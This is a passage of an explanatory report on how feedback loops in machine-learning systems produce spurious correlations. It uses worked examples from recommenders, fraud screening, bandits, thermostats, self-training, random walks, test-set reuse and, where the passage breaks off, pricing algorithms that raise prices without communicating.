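# How feedback loops in machine learning create correlations between unrelated data

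## Repeated learning and the meaning of a spurious correlation

A feedback loop in machine learning occurs when a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from or acts on. For example, an online shop's recommender shows customers certain products, and their subsequent purchases go into the data for its next version. A bank's credit model rejects some applicants, so the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. Such data reflect both the world and the system's own past choices. As a result, two quantities that are unrelated outside the system can become correlated in its records, and people or programs may then act on the correlation as if it were a fact about customers or borrowers.

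"Recurrent" here means that the learning repeats. It does not refer to recurrent neural networks, which are models that process a sequence one element at a time.

### One learning round in a shop

A learning round is one cycle of collecting data, training or updating a model, and using its output. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) divides a recommender's cycle into collection (from users to data), learning (from data to model) and serving (from model back to users).

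The shop starts with a log of past behaviour: purchases, searches, how long each visitor stayed on a page. From this log it trains a scoring function, which De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write as s(u, i, c): the expected value of recommending item i to user u in context c, where the context might be the time of day or the type of device. An older and simpler version, still the basis of much current practice, gives each user a vector p_u and each item a vector q_i, usually of 20 to 100 numbers, and multiplies them:

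s(u, i) = p_u · q_i

Training finds numbers that fit the log, and nobody decides in advance what those numbers stand for. Two products therefore tend to end up with similar vectors when the same people bought them, whatever the reason.

When a customer arrives, the shop scores a large set of products and displays the highest-scoring ones in descending order. The customer can react only to the products displayed, and those near the top attract more attention regardless of their merit. The shop adds the customer's reactions to the log and trains the model again.

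The loop closes when customers' reactions enter the training data, because the next model is then fitted to a log that its predecessor helped to produce. A recommender trained only once would influence sales but never learn from the sales it had influenced. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that a missing purchase in that log is ambiguous, since the customer may have disliked the product or may never have seen it. In this report, selective recording means collecting data only on cases that the system chose, flagged or showed.

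The same reactions can end up in the test data. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, warn that the shop then tests its model on cases that the model itself selected. They cite an earlier survey of work on popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour what is already popular. Of the 127 studies in that survey, 115 tested their methods on fixed data and ignored later updates of the model. Most of that literature therefore covers only a single round, which is too short for a feedback loop to appear.

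### Correlation, confounders and three kinds of link

Two quantities correlate when knowing one helps to predict the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example that fewer people drink their morning coffee outdoors as Montreal gets colder. The relationship need not be a straight line. In this example, it levels off on warm days once every table is full. The definition also doesn't require any particular reason for the correlation.

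To find out whether a link between two quantities is causal, researchers intervene by changing one and checking whether the other changes too. A correlation is spurious if changing one quantity would not change the other, because the correlation arises from chance, from the selection of cases or from a confounder, which is a third factor that influences both.

Bell and Wang use the moon to illustrate two kinds of correlation. In one sample, air pollution appeared to follow the moon's phase, but this was chance, and the correlation disappeared in a new sample. The range of the tide and the brightness of the night also correlate, but this correlation lasts because a confounder, the moon's phase, drives both. Someone without a tide table could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness of the nights, this year and next, although brightening the beach with floodlights would not change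 the tides.

A spurious correlation can be good for prediction as long as the confounder keeps acting in the same way, but sometimes that changes. Bell and Wang recount a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model had picked up on a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals put it in slightly different positions, so its position indicated the hospital, and therefore something about how common pneumonia was there. At a fourth hospital, the token's position may not carry any information about disease.

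An induced correlation is one that the system's own operation has put into the data. For example, suppose a shop with 1,000 customers sells camping lanterns and coffee grinders, and liking one has nothing to do with liking the other. One in ten customers who see a product buys it, and nobody buys a product they haven't seen. The recommender shows both products to the same 500 customers and neither to the rest. On average, 50 people buy a lantern, 50 buy a grinder and 5 buy both.

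In the log, 5 of the 50 grinder buyers (10%) also bought a lantern, compared with 45 of the other 950 customers (just under 5%). Buying a grinder seems to double the chance of buying a lantern. But among the 500 customers who saw both products, the difference disappears, because 5 of the 50 grinder buyers and 45 of the 450 others bought a lantern, which is 10% of each group. The confounder is the display, which the shop created. A larger sample would help with a chance correlation but not with this one, because the percentages would be the same with a million customers and the same display rule.

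The induced link also predicts well until the shop changes its display. A model trained on this log will tend to score lanterns higher for grinder buyers, so the shop will show lanterns to more of them, and the next log will contain the link again.

All three kinds of link mislead someone who wants to change an outcome. A manager who notices the link in the log might discount grinders to sell more lanterns. If the link was chance, lantern sales do not change. They also do not change if the link came from a confounder outside the shop, such as a recent house move that leads people to buy both, because a discount does not make anyone move house. The same is true of the induced link, provided that the display stays the same.

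The discount will work, however, if the recommender has since begun to show lanterns to people because they bought grinders. More grinder purchases then lead to more lantern displays, and so to more lantern sales. The correlation, spurious in the first round, has become causal in the second, but only through the recommender. The manager would still be wrong about what customers like, and the effect would end when the shop changed its ranking rule.

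Machine-learning researchers often use "spurious" more loosely than statisticians do. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the statistical definition but focuses on inessential features of an input, such as the background of a photograph, whose link with the correct label tends to break when the data change. It traces these links to selection bias, groups of unequal size and sampling noise. In a first reading of 65 papers, Bell and Wang found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, did not carry over to new data, were not what a human would use, or could do harm.

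For feedback loops, the statistical meaning of "spurious correlation" is safer to use. An induced correlation can hold extremely well in new data because the system keeps producing it. A researcher who checked only whether correlations held in new data would therefore accept the one between the lantern and the grinder.

### From emergent bias to hidden feedback loops

The idea that a computer system can go wrong through use, after its design is finished, is older than modern recommenders. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished emergent bias, which appears only once real people use a system, from bias that the system takes over from society and bias that comes from technical constraints. Emergent bias, in their account, arises when a society's knowledge or values change, or when users differ from those the designers expected. In these cases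 the world changes around a fixed program, whereas in a feedback loop the program also changes, partly in response to its own effects.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, described that situation. Technical debt is the extra maintenance work that builds up when programmers take shortcuts. Live systems that update over time often end up influencing their own behaviour, the paper observed, which makes it hard to predict before release what a model will do. In a direct feedback loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, as the shop's recommender does. Sculley and colleagues thought such loops laborious to analyse but at least a recognisable statistical problem. Varying some of a system's choices at random, which researchers call exploration, can weaken a direct loop, as can keeping part of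 the data from being influenced by the model.

They worried more about hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. For example, one system may select the products on a web page while another selects the reviews. Improving the first changes what visitors click on, and the second then adapts to the new clicks. The systems can also belong to different companies. Two investment firms may each run a model that predicts share prices, and a bug in one firm's model can change what the other firm buys. Loops are even harder to notice when they act slowly, for instance because engineers rarely update the models.

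Sculley and colleagues also describe what happens when two inputs are strongly correlated but only one is the more direct cause. Many learning methods give equal weight to both, or even select the non-causal one, which makes the system brittle if the correlation later changes. They do not connect this hazard with feedback loops, but the two are closely related because a loop can produce the correlated inputs, and ordinary training cannot distinguish which one matters. The paper is based on the engineers' experience and gives no measurements of how often any of this occurs.

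Later authors widened the term "hidden feedback loop" to cover any loop that runs through the outside world or another system, and that the system's builders therefore did not plan for. Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of hidden feedback loops in continuous machine learning systems*, showed how a loop can run through the behaviour of people who use a single system that predicts house prices. If buyers and sellers take the prediction as a guide, sale prices drift towards it, and the system is then trained on those prices.

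### Five places where a decision can feed back

The term "feedback loop" is too broad to identify what went wrong in a given system. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) therefore sorts loops into five types, based on which part of the decision process a decision changes, and checks the scheme against 24 papers. A lender can have all five types at once.

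| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example at a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes to the system next | People from a group with many refusals stop applying |
| Individual | The person's actual characteristics | A loan, or the lack of one, changes someone's real ability to repay |
| Feature | The measurements that the model uses as inputs | The credit score rises after repayment and falls after default |
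| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | The lender sees repayment only from people who received a loan |
| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A high interest rate for a "risky" borrower makes default more likely |

The shop's recommender is mainly a case of the ML model loop, since only displayed products receive reactions. If new cases enter the data regardless of what the system decides, there is no ML model loop, however often the engineers retrain the model. Self-training is a related arrangement that involves no customer or borrower. The model trains on outputs that it or an earlier version of it produced.

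Sampling loops can be hard to see from inside a company because dissatisfied users drop out of the data. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that understand non-native speakers poorly. Some of these speakers stop using the product, so a growing share of the recordings comes from native speakers, and the next model may serve non-native speakers even worse.

People can also respond strategically, creating what the authors call an adversarial loop. A student who learns that a college weighs test scores may study the subject, which improves their knowledge of it, or practise the test, which raises only the score. Both raise the chance of admission, but practising the test weakens the link between the score and what the college wanted to know.

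To compare the types of feedback loop, Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups and one item to recommend. Each user had a level of interest between 0 and 1. The platform used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, to predict clicks from past clicks. It showed the item when the prediction exceeded 0.5 and retrained the model after each round. The researchers simulated each type of loop in a separate run.

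In the run with a sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers were more likely to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 within 10,000 steps. In the run with an outcome loop, users were 20% more likely to click if they received a recommendation and 20% less likely if they didn't. Predictions drifted from the users' true interest and settled about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other, because clicks depended on the platform's decisions as well as on interest, and the model could not separate the two.

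The feature loop had the opposite effect. The platform began by underestimating the second group's interest by 0.2, and fresh observations removed the error over 50,000 steps. A loop can correct a mistake as well as entrench one. The term "positive feedback" can therefore mislead newcomers, because engineers use it for a loop that amplifies a change, whether or not anyone welcomes the result.

These runs are small worked examples. They assume that disappointed users leave and that recommendations shift clicks by a fifth, and the outcomes follow largely from those assumptions. The runs make it plausible that different loops need different remedies, but they can't establish how common each type is. The classification identifies where a decision re-enters the process, but not which two quantities become correlated as a result. That depends on finer details, such as what the system showed to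 whom and which influences the model left out.

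## Theory: five ways a feedback loop can link unrelated quantities

A feedback loop can create a correlation in data in at least five ways. The system may record only some cases, act on the quantities it measures, retrain on its own output, carry running totals from one learning round to the next, or produce test scores that its engineers use to guide their search for patterns. Simple arithmetic is enough to derive each effect, but a real system may not meet the assumptions, and some of the effects vanish after a small change to the set-up.

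### Selective recording

Suppose a bank's fraud system checks the size and destination of each payment. Half of all payments are large, half go abroad, and size is independent of destination. The system passes a payment to an investigator if it is large, foreign or both, and the bank keeps detailed records only of payments an investigator sees.

Of 400 payments, 100 are large and foreign, 100 large and domestic, 100 small and foreign, and 100 small and domestic. The small domestic payments never enter the record. Of the 300 that do, two thirds are large and two thirds are foreign. If the traits were still independent, four ninths of the recorded payments, or about 133, would be both large and foreign, but only 100 are.

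The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is their covariance (the average product of their deviations from their own averages) divided by the product of their standard deviations (the typical size of those deviations). It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear link. For the bank's record it comes to

r = (1/3 − 2/3 × 2/3) / (2/3 × 1/3) = −0.5

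Every small payment in the record went abroad, so a model trained on the record would predict with full confidence that any small payment is foreign. That prediction would be wrong for half of the bank's small payments.

A payment's size and destination both influence whether it enters the record, so an analyst who looks only at recorded payments finds the two correlated even though nothing influences both. Statisticians call such a common effect a collider. In the example of the lantern and the grinder, by contrast, the shop's display influenced both purchases.

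The mechanism needs a recording rule that treats the two traits jointly. Write s for the share of each kind of payment that the bank records. If the traits are independent among all payments, the odds that a large payment in the record is foreign, divided by the same odds for a small payment, equal

(s_both × s_neither) / (s_large only × s_foreign only)

A ratio of 1 means no link. If the bank recorded 90% of large payments and 30% of small ones, whatever their destination, the ratio would be 1, and the record would over-represent large payments but contain no false correlation. Under the investigators' rule, s_neither is 0, so the ratio is also 0.

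If the bank also records a random 10% of the small domestic payments it normally ignores, the correlation r weakens only from −0.5 to −0.41. An analyst who knows the 10% rate can remove the correlation by counting each of those payments ten times. Retraining alone never removes it, because each new batch of records passes through the same filter.

### Averages from adaptively collected data

Selective recording also distorts averages when past results determine what the system tries next. The standard model of this is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A program repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and receives only the result of the option it chose.

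Suppose a shop is testing products A and B, and half of the visitors who see either one buy it. The shop shows each product to one visitor, then shows a third visitor whichever product has the better purchase rate so far, or A in a tie. If the shop repeats this trial 400 times, the expected results for product A are as follows.

- In 200 repetitions the first visitor buys A. The shop shows A again, and its purchase rate ends at 0.75 on average.
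- In 100 repetitions nobody buys either product. The tie sends A to the third visitor, and its rate ends at 0.25 on average.
- In 100 repetitions A fails and B sells. The shop shows B again, and A's rate stays at 0.

Over all 400 repetitions, the observed rates of A and B both average 0.4375, although the true rate is 0.5. A product with a lucky start is displayed more often, which pulls its observed rate back towards the true rate, while a product with an unlucky start is not displayed again, so its low rate is never corrected.

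In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved that this holds under two conditions, which common bandit programs meet. First, all else being equal, a better record for an option must never make the program less likely to choose it. Second, when the program passes over an option, that option's exact results must not affect which of the others it picks. Each option's expected sample average is then at or below its true average, and equals it only if the number of times the program tries the option doesn't depend on that option's results.

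Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula that connects this bias to correlation. For an option that the program has tried N times,

bias = −Cov(observed average, N) / E[N]

where Cov is the covariance and E[N] is the expected number of tries. In the shop's trial the covariance is about 0.109 and E[N] is 1.75, which gives a bias of −0.0625, as the count above did. The covariance is itself an induced correlation. When the shop showed A twice, A's purchase rate averaged 0.58, and when it showed A once, the rate was 0. An analyst who compared the two would conclude that frequent display goes with a better product, although A is the same product in every repetition.

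Shin and colleagues also objected that Nie's title was "unfortunately misleading for practitioners". The theorem covers the case where the analyst fixes both the option and the time in advance. In practice, people often stop a trial when the results look good and then report the winning option, and both habits raise the reported average. For example, if one visitor in ten buys a product and the shop ends its trial at the first sale, the reported purchase rate will average about 26%.

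In the shop's trial, A and B both have a true rate of 0.5, and their measured rates each average 0.44. If the shop reports only the rate of whichever product finishes ahead, that rate averages 0.69. The net bias can therefore be upward or downward, and a company that launches the winner of such a trial should often expect it to do worse than it did in the trial.

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated how large the downward bias is in a long run for a family of programs that includes UCB1, a standard bandit method. UCB1 gives each option a score equal to its average so far plus a bonus of √(2 log t / n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times it has tried the option. It then chooses the option with the highest score, so the bonus makes it return to options it has rarely tried.

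Under UCB1, the bias measured in standard errors (the usual margin of sampling error) shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the total number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles log T, which cuts this bias by less than a third. For an option that is better than all the others, however, the bias soon becomes negligible. The bias matters most when several options tie for best, because the program keeps switching between them in response to noise.

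The bias can be small even when it decays slowly. For two products that are each bought by half of their viewers, the leading term of Wang and colleagues' formula puts the observed rate about 0.07 standard errors too low after 1,000 displays and 0.05 after a million. This bias can roughly double when many options tie. More exploration reduces it but loses more reward. Within this family, halving the standardised bias roughly quadruples the lost reward. The result applies only when the program's division of tries settles down over time, and it does not cover programs that choose partly at random, such as Thompson sampling.

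### The system's own actions

A system that acts on the world can hide a real effect and create a false one in its place. The thermostat is the simplest case. Suppose a house loses half a kilowatt of heat for every degree by which the room is warmer than the air outside. The room then settles at

room temperature = outdoor temperature + 2 × heating in kilowatts

so each extra kilowatt warms the room by 2 degrees. A perfect thermostat set to 20 degrees supplies exactly the heat that the weather requires. A slightly weak one supplies 90% of it.

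| Outdoor temperature (°C) | Heating, perfect thermostat (kW) | Room (°C) | Heating, weak thermostat (kW) | Room (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 20 | 6.75 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 4.5 | 19 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 20 | 2.25 | 19.5 |

With the perfect thermostat, heating quadruples between the warmest and the coldest day while the room temperature stays the same. Someone with only the log would conclude that heating is unrelated to room temperature. In the log, heating and outdoor temperature would also have a correlation of −1. The thermostat's rule creates this link, not the physics of the boiler, so the link would disappear if the owner ran the boiler on a timer. While the thermostat is on, heating also correlates with everything else that follows the weather, such as the number of people wearing scarves.

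In the weak thermostat's log, the room is coldest when the heating is highest. A straight line fitted to those points has a slope of −0.22 degrees per kilowatt, as if heating cooled the room.

This is a case of omitted-variable bias, the error in an estimated effect when a correlated influence is left out of the model. For a straight-line model,

estimated effect = true effect + (effect of the omitted influence) × (change in that influence per unit of the included one)

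A one-degree change outdoors changes the room temperature by one degree. Under the perfect thermostat, each extra kilowatt coincides with a fall of 2 degrees outdoors, so the estimate is 2 − 2 = 0. Under the weak thermostat, the fall is 2.22 degrees, so the estimate is 2 − 2.22 = −0.22. The same formula applies to pricing programs that leave a rival's price out of their models.

Adding outdoor temperature to the model solves the problem if the thermostat reacts imperfectly and a little irregularly. With a perfect thermostat it doesn't, because heating and outdoor temperature are perfectly correlated and the data fit many explanations equally well, including that neither affects the room's temperature. The analyst needs variation in heating that is unrelated to the weather. If the owner turned the heating up by one kilowatt on randomly chosen days, the room would be 2 degrees warmer on those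 days.

The danger in a learning system arises when the next model is trained on the logged data. If engineers trained a new controller on the perfect thermostat's log and let it save money, it might switch the heating off, and on a freezing day the room would fall to 0 degrees. A fraud team could make a similar mistake. If investigators stop nearly all the fraud among flagged payments, those payments will rarely cause losses in the log, and a model trained on those losses would stop flagging them. Both examples assume that the system responds to something that also affects the outcome, and that the next model does not account for that response.

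### Retraining on the system's own output

Self-training can turn a weak chance correlation into a strong one without any customer, borrower or change in the weather. Take 400 records with a feature x that has no real connection with the label y, the value that the model should predict. In a sample of this size, two unrelated quantities show a correlation of at least 0.10, in one direction or the other, about one time in twenty. Suppose that x and y happen to have a correlation of exactly 0.10, and scale both so that their average is 0 and their variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1. The best straight-line model is then

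prediction = 0.10 × x

In each round the system picks a random half of the records and replaces their labels with the model's predictions. It then fits the model again on all 400 records.

The slope stays at 0.10, apart from sampling variation. The untouched labels still follow the old line on average, and the replaced labels lie exactly on it. But the replaced labels have lost their scatter. A prediction has a variance of only 0.10² = 0.01, so the variance v of the labels changes from round to round according to

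new v = ½ × old v + ½ × 0.01

The correlation is the slope divided by the standard deviation of the labels, or 0.10/√v, and it rises as v falls.

| Rounds of retraining | Slope | Variance of the labels | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.258 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.37 |

After ten rounds the correlation exceeds 0.95, but the system has learned nothing new about x, and the predicted effect of x on y is the same as at the start. Retraining has only removed the noise that made it clear how little x explained. In an ordinary significance test, which assumes that the labels are independent observations, the original link would be about 2 standard errors from zero, which is borderline. After four rounds it would be 8 standard errors from zero, which would normally be taken as beyond doubt.

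The steady rise in correlation depends on point predictions, the single best guess for each record. If the system instead adds random noise to each prediction, with a variance of 0.99 to match the original labels' scatter around the line, each replaced label has a variance of 0.01 + 0.99 = 1. The overall variance then stays at 1, and the correlation stays at 0.10 on average. For categories, always choosing the most likely class corresponds to a point prediction, and drawing a class at random in the right proportions corresponds to adding noise. Always choosing the most likely class can turn the majority class into the only class, a case that Veprikov and his co-authors credit to Taori and Hashimoto (2023).

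The example also assumes that no new real labels arrive. If each round used 400 new records, half with real labels and half with labels from the model, the real labels would show no link with x, so the slope would halve each round, from 0.10 to 0.05 to 0.025, and the false link would disappear. It persists in the example because the system keeps reusing the same records.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, treat the long-run behaviour of such loops in more general terms. They describe the data in round t by a probability density f_t, a curve whose height shows how common each value is. One round of sampling, training and use turns f_t into f_{t+1}, by whatever procedure the system follows. The main theorem starts from an upper limit on these curves. Suppose there is a fixed function g with a finite total area, and a sequence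 of non-negative numbers ψ_t, such that in n dimensions

f_t(x) ≤ ψ_t^n × |g(ψ_t × x)|

for every round t and every value x. The number ψ_t works like a zoom setting. A large ψ_t squeezes the envelope on the right-hand side into a narrow spike around zero, and a small ψ_t flattens it. If ψ_t grows without limit, the density f_t collapses to a single spike at zero. If ψ_t shrinks to zero, f_t spreads out until no bounded region holds any noticeable share of it.

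Veprikov and colleagues apply this to the model's prediction errors, the differences between label and prediction. A spike at zero means the errors vanish, which they call a positive feedback loop. A curve that keeps getting flatter means the errors grow without limit.

To test the theory, they ran linear models on two artificial data sets of 2,000 records with ten features. They varied how often a prediction replaced a real label and how much noise was added to the prediction. When every new label was a bare prediction, the errors shrank towards zero. When every new label was a prediction plus noise with three times the variance of the model's own error, the errors grew. When only a tenth of the new labels used predictions, with noise about the same size as the model's error, the distribution hardly changed. These results match the arithmetic above, in which predictions reduce scatter unless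 realistic noise is added to them.

The theorem classifies possible outcomes more than it predicts which one will occur. Its argument depends mostly on the envelope, and an engineer would still have to find out whether a given system has one and which way ψ_t moves. The theorem also concerns prediction errors, not correlations between features, and the features never changed in the experiments. Connecting the errors to the irrelevant feature x requires a further step. If the errors vanish while the slope on x stays away from zero, the labels become an exact function of the model's inputs, including x. When x is the only input, its correlation with the label approaches 1 or −1. Vanishing errors would also look like success on a dashboard, because the model's measured accuracy improves as the labels move closer to its predictions.

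### Accumulating totals

Realistic noise stops the correlation in the retraining example from climbing steadily, but with 400 records, the slope still shifts up or down at random by about 0.04 each round, and nothing corrects these shifts. The slope therefore behaves much like a random walk, a quantity that adds a new random step to its previous value each time. Other quantities in a learning system can behave the same way, such as a running popularity score or a model weight that changes slightly with each update.

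Two independent random walks often appear closely related. If one drifts upwards over 50 rounds while the other drifts downwards, their correlation will be strongly negative, and another pair of runs could just as easily give a strongly positive one. These correlations arise without a confounder or any selection of cases.

The British statistician Udny Yule raised the problem in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). He compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual test, the odds against such a figure arising by chance were many millions to one. Yule thought the correlation was "simply sheer nonsense", though he imagined an enthusiast crediting both declines to the progress of science.

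He traced the error to the test's assumption that each observation is independent of the others. A death rate that was low last year will probably be low this year too, so 46 years of data contain far fewer than 46 independent pieces of evidence. To show how misleading this can be, he took two regular waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero, but over a short stretch both waves are nearly straight lines, so the correlation is usually close to 1 or −1, far from the true value.

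Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, tested pairs of independent 50-step random walks for a relationship at the 5% level. A valid test would raise a false alarm in 5% of cases, but the ordinary test did so in 76 of 100 simulations. When they used five unrelated walks to explain a sixth, the figure rose to 96. They calculated that, for two walks of this length, a coefficient should be about 11.2 estimated standard errors from zero, rather than the usual 2, before an analyst calls it significant.

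More data does not shrink the chance correlations between two independent random walks. In an ordinary sample, such correlations shrink as the number of observations grows, but a random walk looks much the same at any scale. Zoomed out, a walk of 10,000 steps has the same kind of long swings as a walk of 100 steps. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner proved in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* that the standard deviation of the correlation settles at nearly 0.5 as the walks get longer. With 10,000 independent observations, it would be 0.01. In simulations of walks with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of the correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83.

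Rank correlations have the same problem as r, even though they use only the order of the values, which limits the influence of extremes. Xie and Zhu (2026) proved in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* that the standard deviations of the two best-known ones, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, stay at about 0.47 and 0.33 however long the walks are. With 2,000 steps, the usual tests find a link when rho exceeds 0.044 or tau exceeds 0.029 in absolute value, so they nearly always find one.

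Zhu and Xie (2026) also studied distance correlation, which can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. In *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, they found an average distance correlation of 0.50 between independent walks of 5,000 steps, compared with 0.025 between the individual steps. A permutation test, which reshuffles one series many times to see what chance would produce, also fails, because reshuffling destroys the slow drift that causes the high correlations.

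In one sense, the two walks are uncorrelated. If someone restarted both systems thousands of times and compared their values at round 50, the correlation across restarts would be near zero. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, proposed calling this the population correlation, to separate it from the empirical correlation, which is computed over time within a single history. A company usually has only one history of its system, so it can measure only the empirical correlation.

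Comparing changes between rounds instead of totals, known as differencing, usually helps. When Granger and Newbold did this with pairs of random walks, false alarms fell from 76 in 100 to 8. They also cite an analysis of British consumption from 1947 to 1962, in which the money supply and autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on current income) seemed to explain 99% of the variation in annual levels but essentially none of the variation in yearly changes. Granger and Newbold did not think differencing would solve the problem in every case, and suggested building models both ways and interpreting the results together.

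The mechanism depends on a quantity that keeps the full effect of past shocks. If a popularity score keeps only a fixed fraction of its old value each round, the effect of old shocks fades. The correlation between two independent series of this kind settles around zero as the record grows, a standard result that *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) restates, but this can take many observations. With 90% carried over, Granger and Newbold's formula gives an average squared correlation of 0.47 for 20 observations. For 2,000 observations, the same formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.07 for the correlation.

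### Repeated search

If an engineer tests 1,000 variables that have nothing to do with the outcome, each at the 5% level, about 50 will appear to matter, even if the data and the test are sound. Two or three of those 50 would pass the test again on fresh data, but all 50 would pass it again on the same data.

Repeated learning makes this worse when the team reuses one test set. The test scores then influence the engineers' decisions about the next version of the model, which closes a loop. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases with yes/no labels set by coin flips, so no model can do better than 50% on new cases. In each of 100 rounds, an engineer invents a feature, also set by coin flips, and checks how often it matches the labels. If it matches less than half of the time, the engineer reverses it. At the end, all 100 features vote on each case.

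A single feature, kept or reversed in this way, matches the labels about 51.3% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance. But all the features lean towards the same 1,000 labels, so their small advantages add up in the vote. The combined model scores about 60% on the test set, although it would be right only half of the time on new cases. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the test score is more than six standard errors above chance.

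The usual remedy for running many tests is a stricter threshold. This works for the list of 1,000 variables if the engineer fixes the list before looking at the data. It fails in the voting example because even a threshold corrected for 101 tests is below four standard errors. The engineer built the final model using the answers to the 100 earlier tests, so it wasn't one of 101 candidates chosen in advance.

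Dwork and co-authors addressed this problem in 2015, in work on adaptive data analysis. Nie and colleagues describe that work as complementary to their own. In adaptive data analysis, the data stay fixed while the analyst's questions depend on earlier answers, whereas a bandit adapts how it collects data. A recommender team can face both problems, since its model determines which reactions are collected and its engineers keep reusing the same test set.

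Self-training can also amplify a chance correlation found by search. Among 1,000 irrelevant features in a set of 400 records, about 50 will have a correlation with the label of at least 0.10, positive or negative. If the engineer keeps one of these and the system then trains on its own predictions as labels, the correlation grows, as in the retraining example. New records can expose the false link only if their labels come from outside the loop. If the model produced some of those labels, they contain the link too, and a test on the new records may confirm a relationship that began as a coincidence.

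## Proof and simulation: pricing programs that never communicate

Competing firms' pricing programs can push each other's prices up without exchanging messages or having data on each other's prices. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) proved this in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* for a simple type of program that estimates demand from its own firm's past prices and sales, charges the price that looks most profitable, and repeats. The firms are connected only through their customers, so this is a hidden feedback loop, much like the one Sculley and colleagues imagined between two investment firms. The loop makes the firms' prices correlated, which distorts each program's estimate of how customers respond to price.

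Earlier research on algorithmic collusion, the term for high prices that pricing programs reach without any human agreement, often relied on a different mechanism. Unlike Baek and colleagues' programs, those in a well-known simulation by Calvano and colleagues (2020) learned to punish a rival's price cut and to reward its return to a high price.

### The market and its two benchmark prices

In the model, each firm's sales depend on its own price and on the average price of its rivals:

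sales = a − b × own price + c × average rival price + random noise

All three constants are positive, and b is larger than c, so a firm's own price affects its sales more than its rivals' prices do. There are no costs, so profit is price times sales. The examples below use two firms with a = b = 1 and c = 1/2. A firm that raises its price by 0.10 loses 0.10 units of sales, but regains half of that if its rival raises its price by the same amount.

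The Nash price is the price at which no firm can earn more by changing its own price alone. A firm whose rivals charge r on average earns most by charging (a + c × r) / (2b), its best response. When every firm charges its best response to the others, the price is

Nash price = a / (2b − c) = 2/3

The monopoly price is the one that the firms would choose if they maximised their total profit together:

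monopoly price = a / (2(b − c)) = 1

Moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price raises each firm's profit from 0.44 to 0.50, while customers pay 50% more per unit and buy 25% less. Competition normally prevents this, because if one firm charges the monopoly price of 1, the other can earn 0.56 by charging 0.75.

Each firm begins with a phase of exploration, in which it sets random prices independently of the others. Baek and colleagues use this phase to represent whatever price history a firm has when it switches its program on, such as prices that its managers once set by hand. The program then fits a straight line to its own firm's history:

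predicted sales = α + β × own price

It charges −α / (2β), the price with the highest predicted profit, then adds the resulting sales to the history and refits the line. The model leaves out rivals' prices, perhaps because the firm cannot observe them in time or because its analysts wanted a simpler model.

### How independent prices become correlated

The first of the proof's three steps concerns the direction in which prices move when exploration ends. During exploration, the firms set prices independently, so rivals' prices only add noise to each firm's sales, and leaving them out causes no bias. Each program therefore starts by charging the best response to its rivals' average exploratory price. If both firms explored around 0.5, both prices rise to 0.625, and if both explored around 0.9, both fall to 0.725. In either case, the two prices move in the same direction from their past averages.

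This happens only from some starting points. If one firm explored prices around 0.5 and the other around 0.9, the first moves up and the second moves down. The theorem covers only cases where all firms start by moving in the same direction, which in practice means they explored similar prices on the same side of the Nash price.

In the second step, the shared movement makes the firms' prices positively correlated, and the correlation lasts. Suppose both prices are rising, so that each is above its own running average. For the pattern to break, one firm's price would have to fall back to its average first. A new observation at the average price does not change the slope of the firm's fitted line. But its rival's average price is still rising, which increases the firm's sales at any given price and shifts the line upwards. This pushes the program's next price up, away from the average, so neither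 firm's price can be the first to cross its average. When prices are falling, the same argument holds in reverse.

The third step is omitted-variable bias, as in the thermostat example:

estimated slope = −b + c × (change in rivals' average price per unit of own price)

When a firm charged more in the past, its rivals usually charged more too, so it lost fewer customers than if it alone had raised its price. In the fitted line, customers therefore appear less sensitive to price than they are. Each program then charges more than the best response to its rivals' average price.

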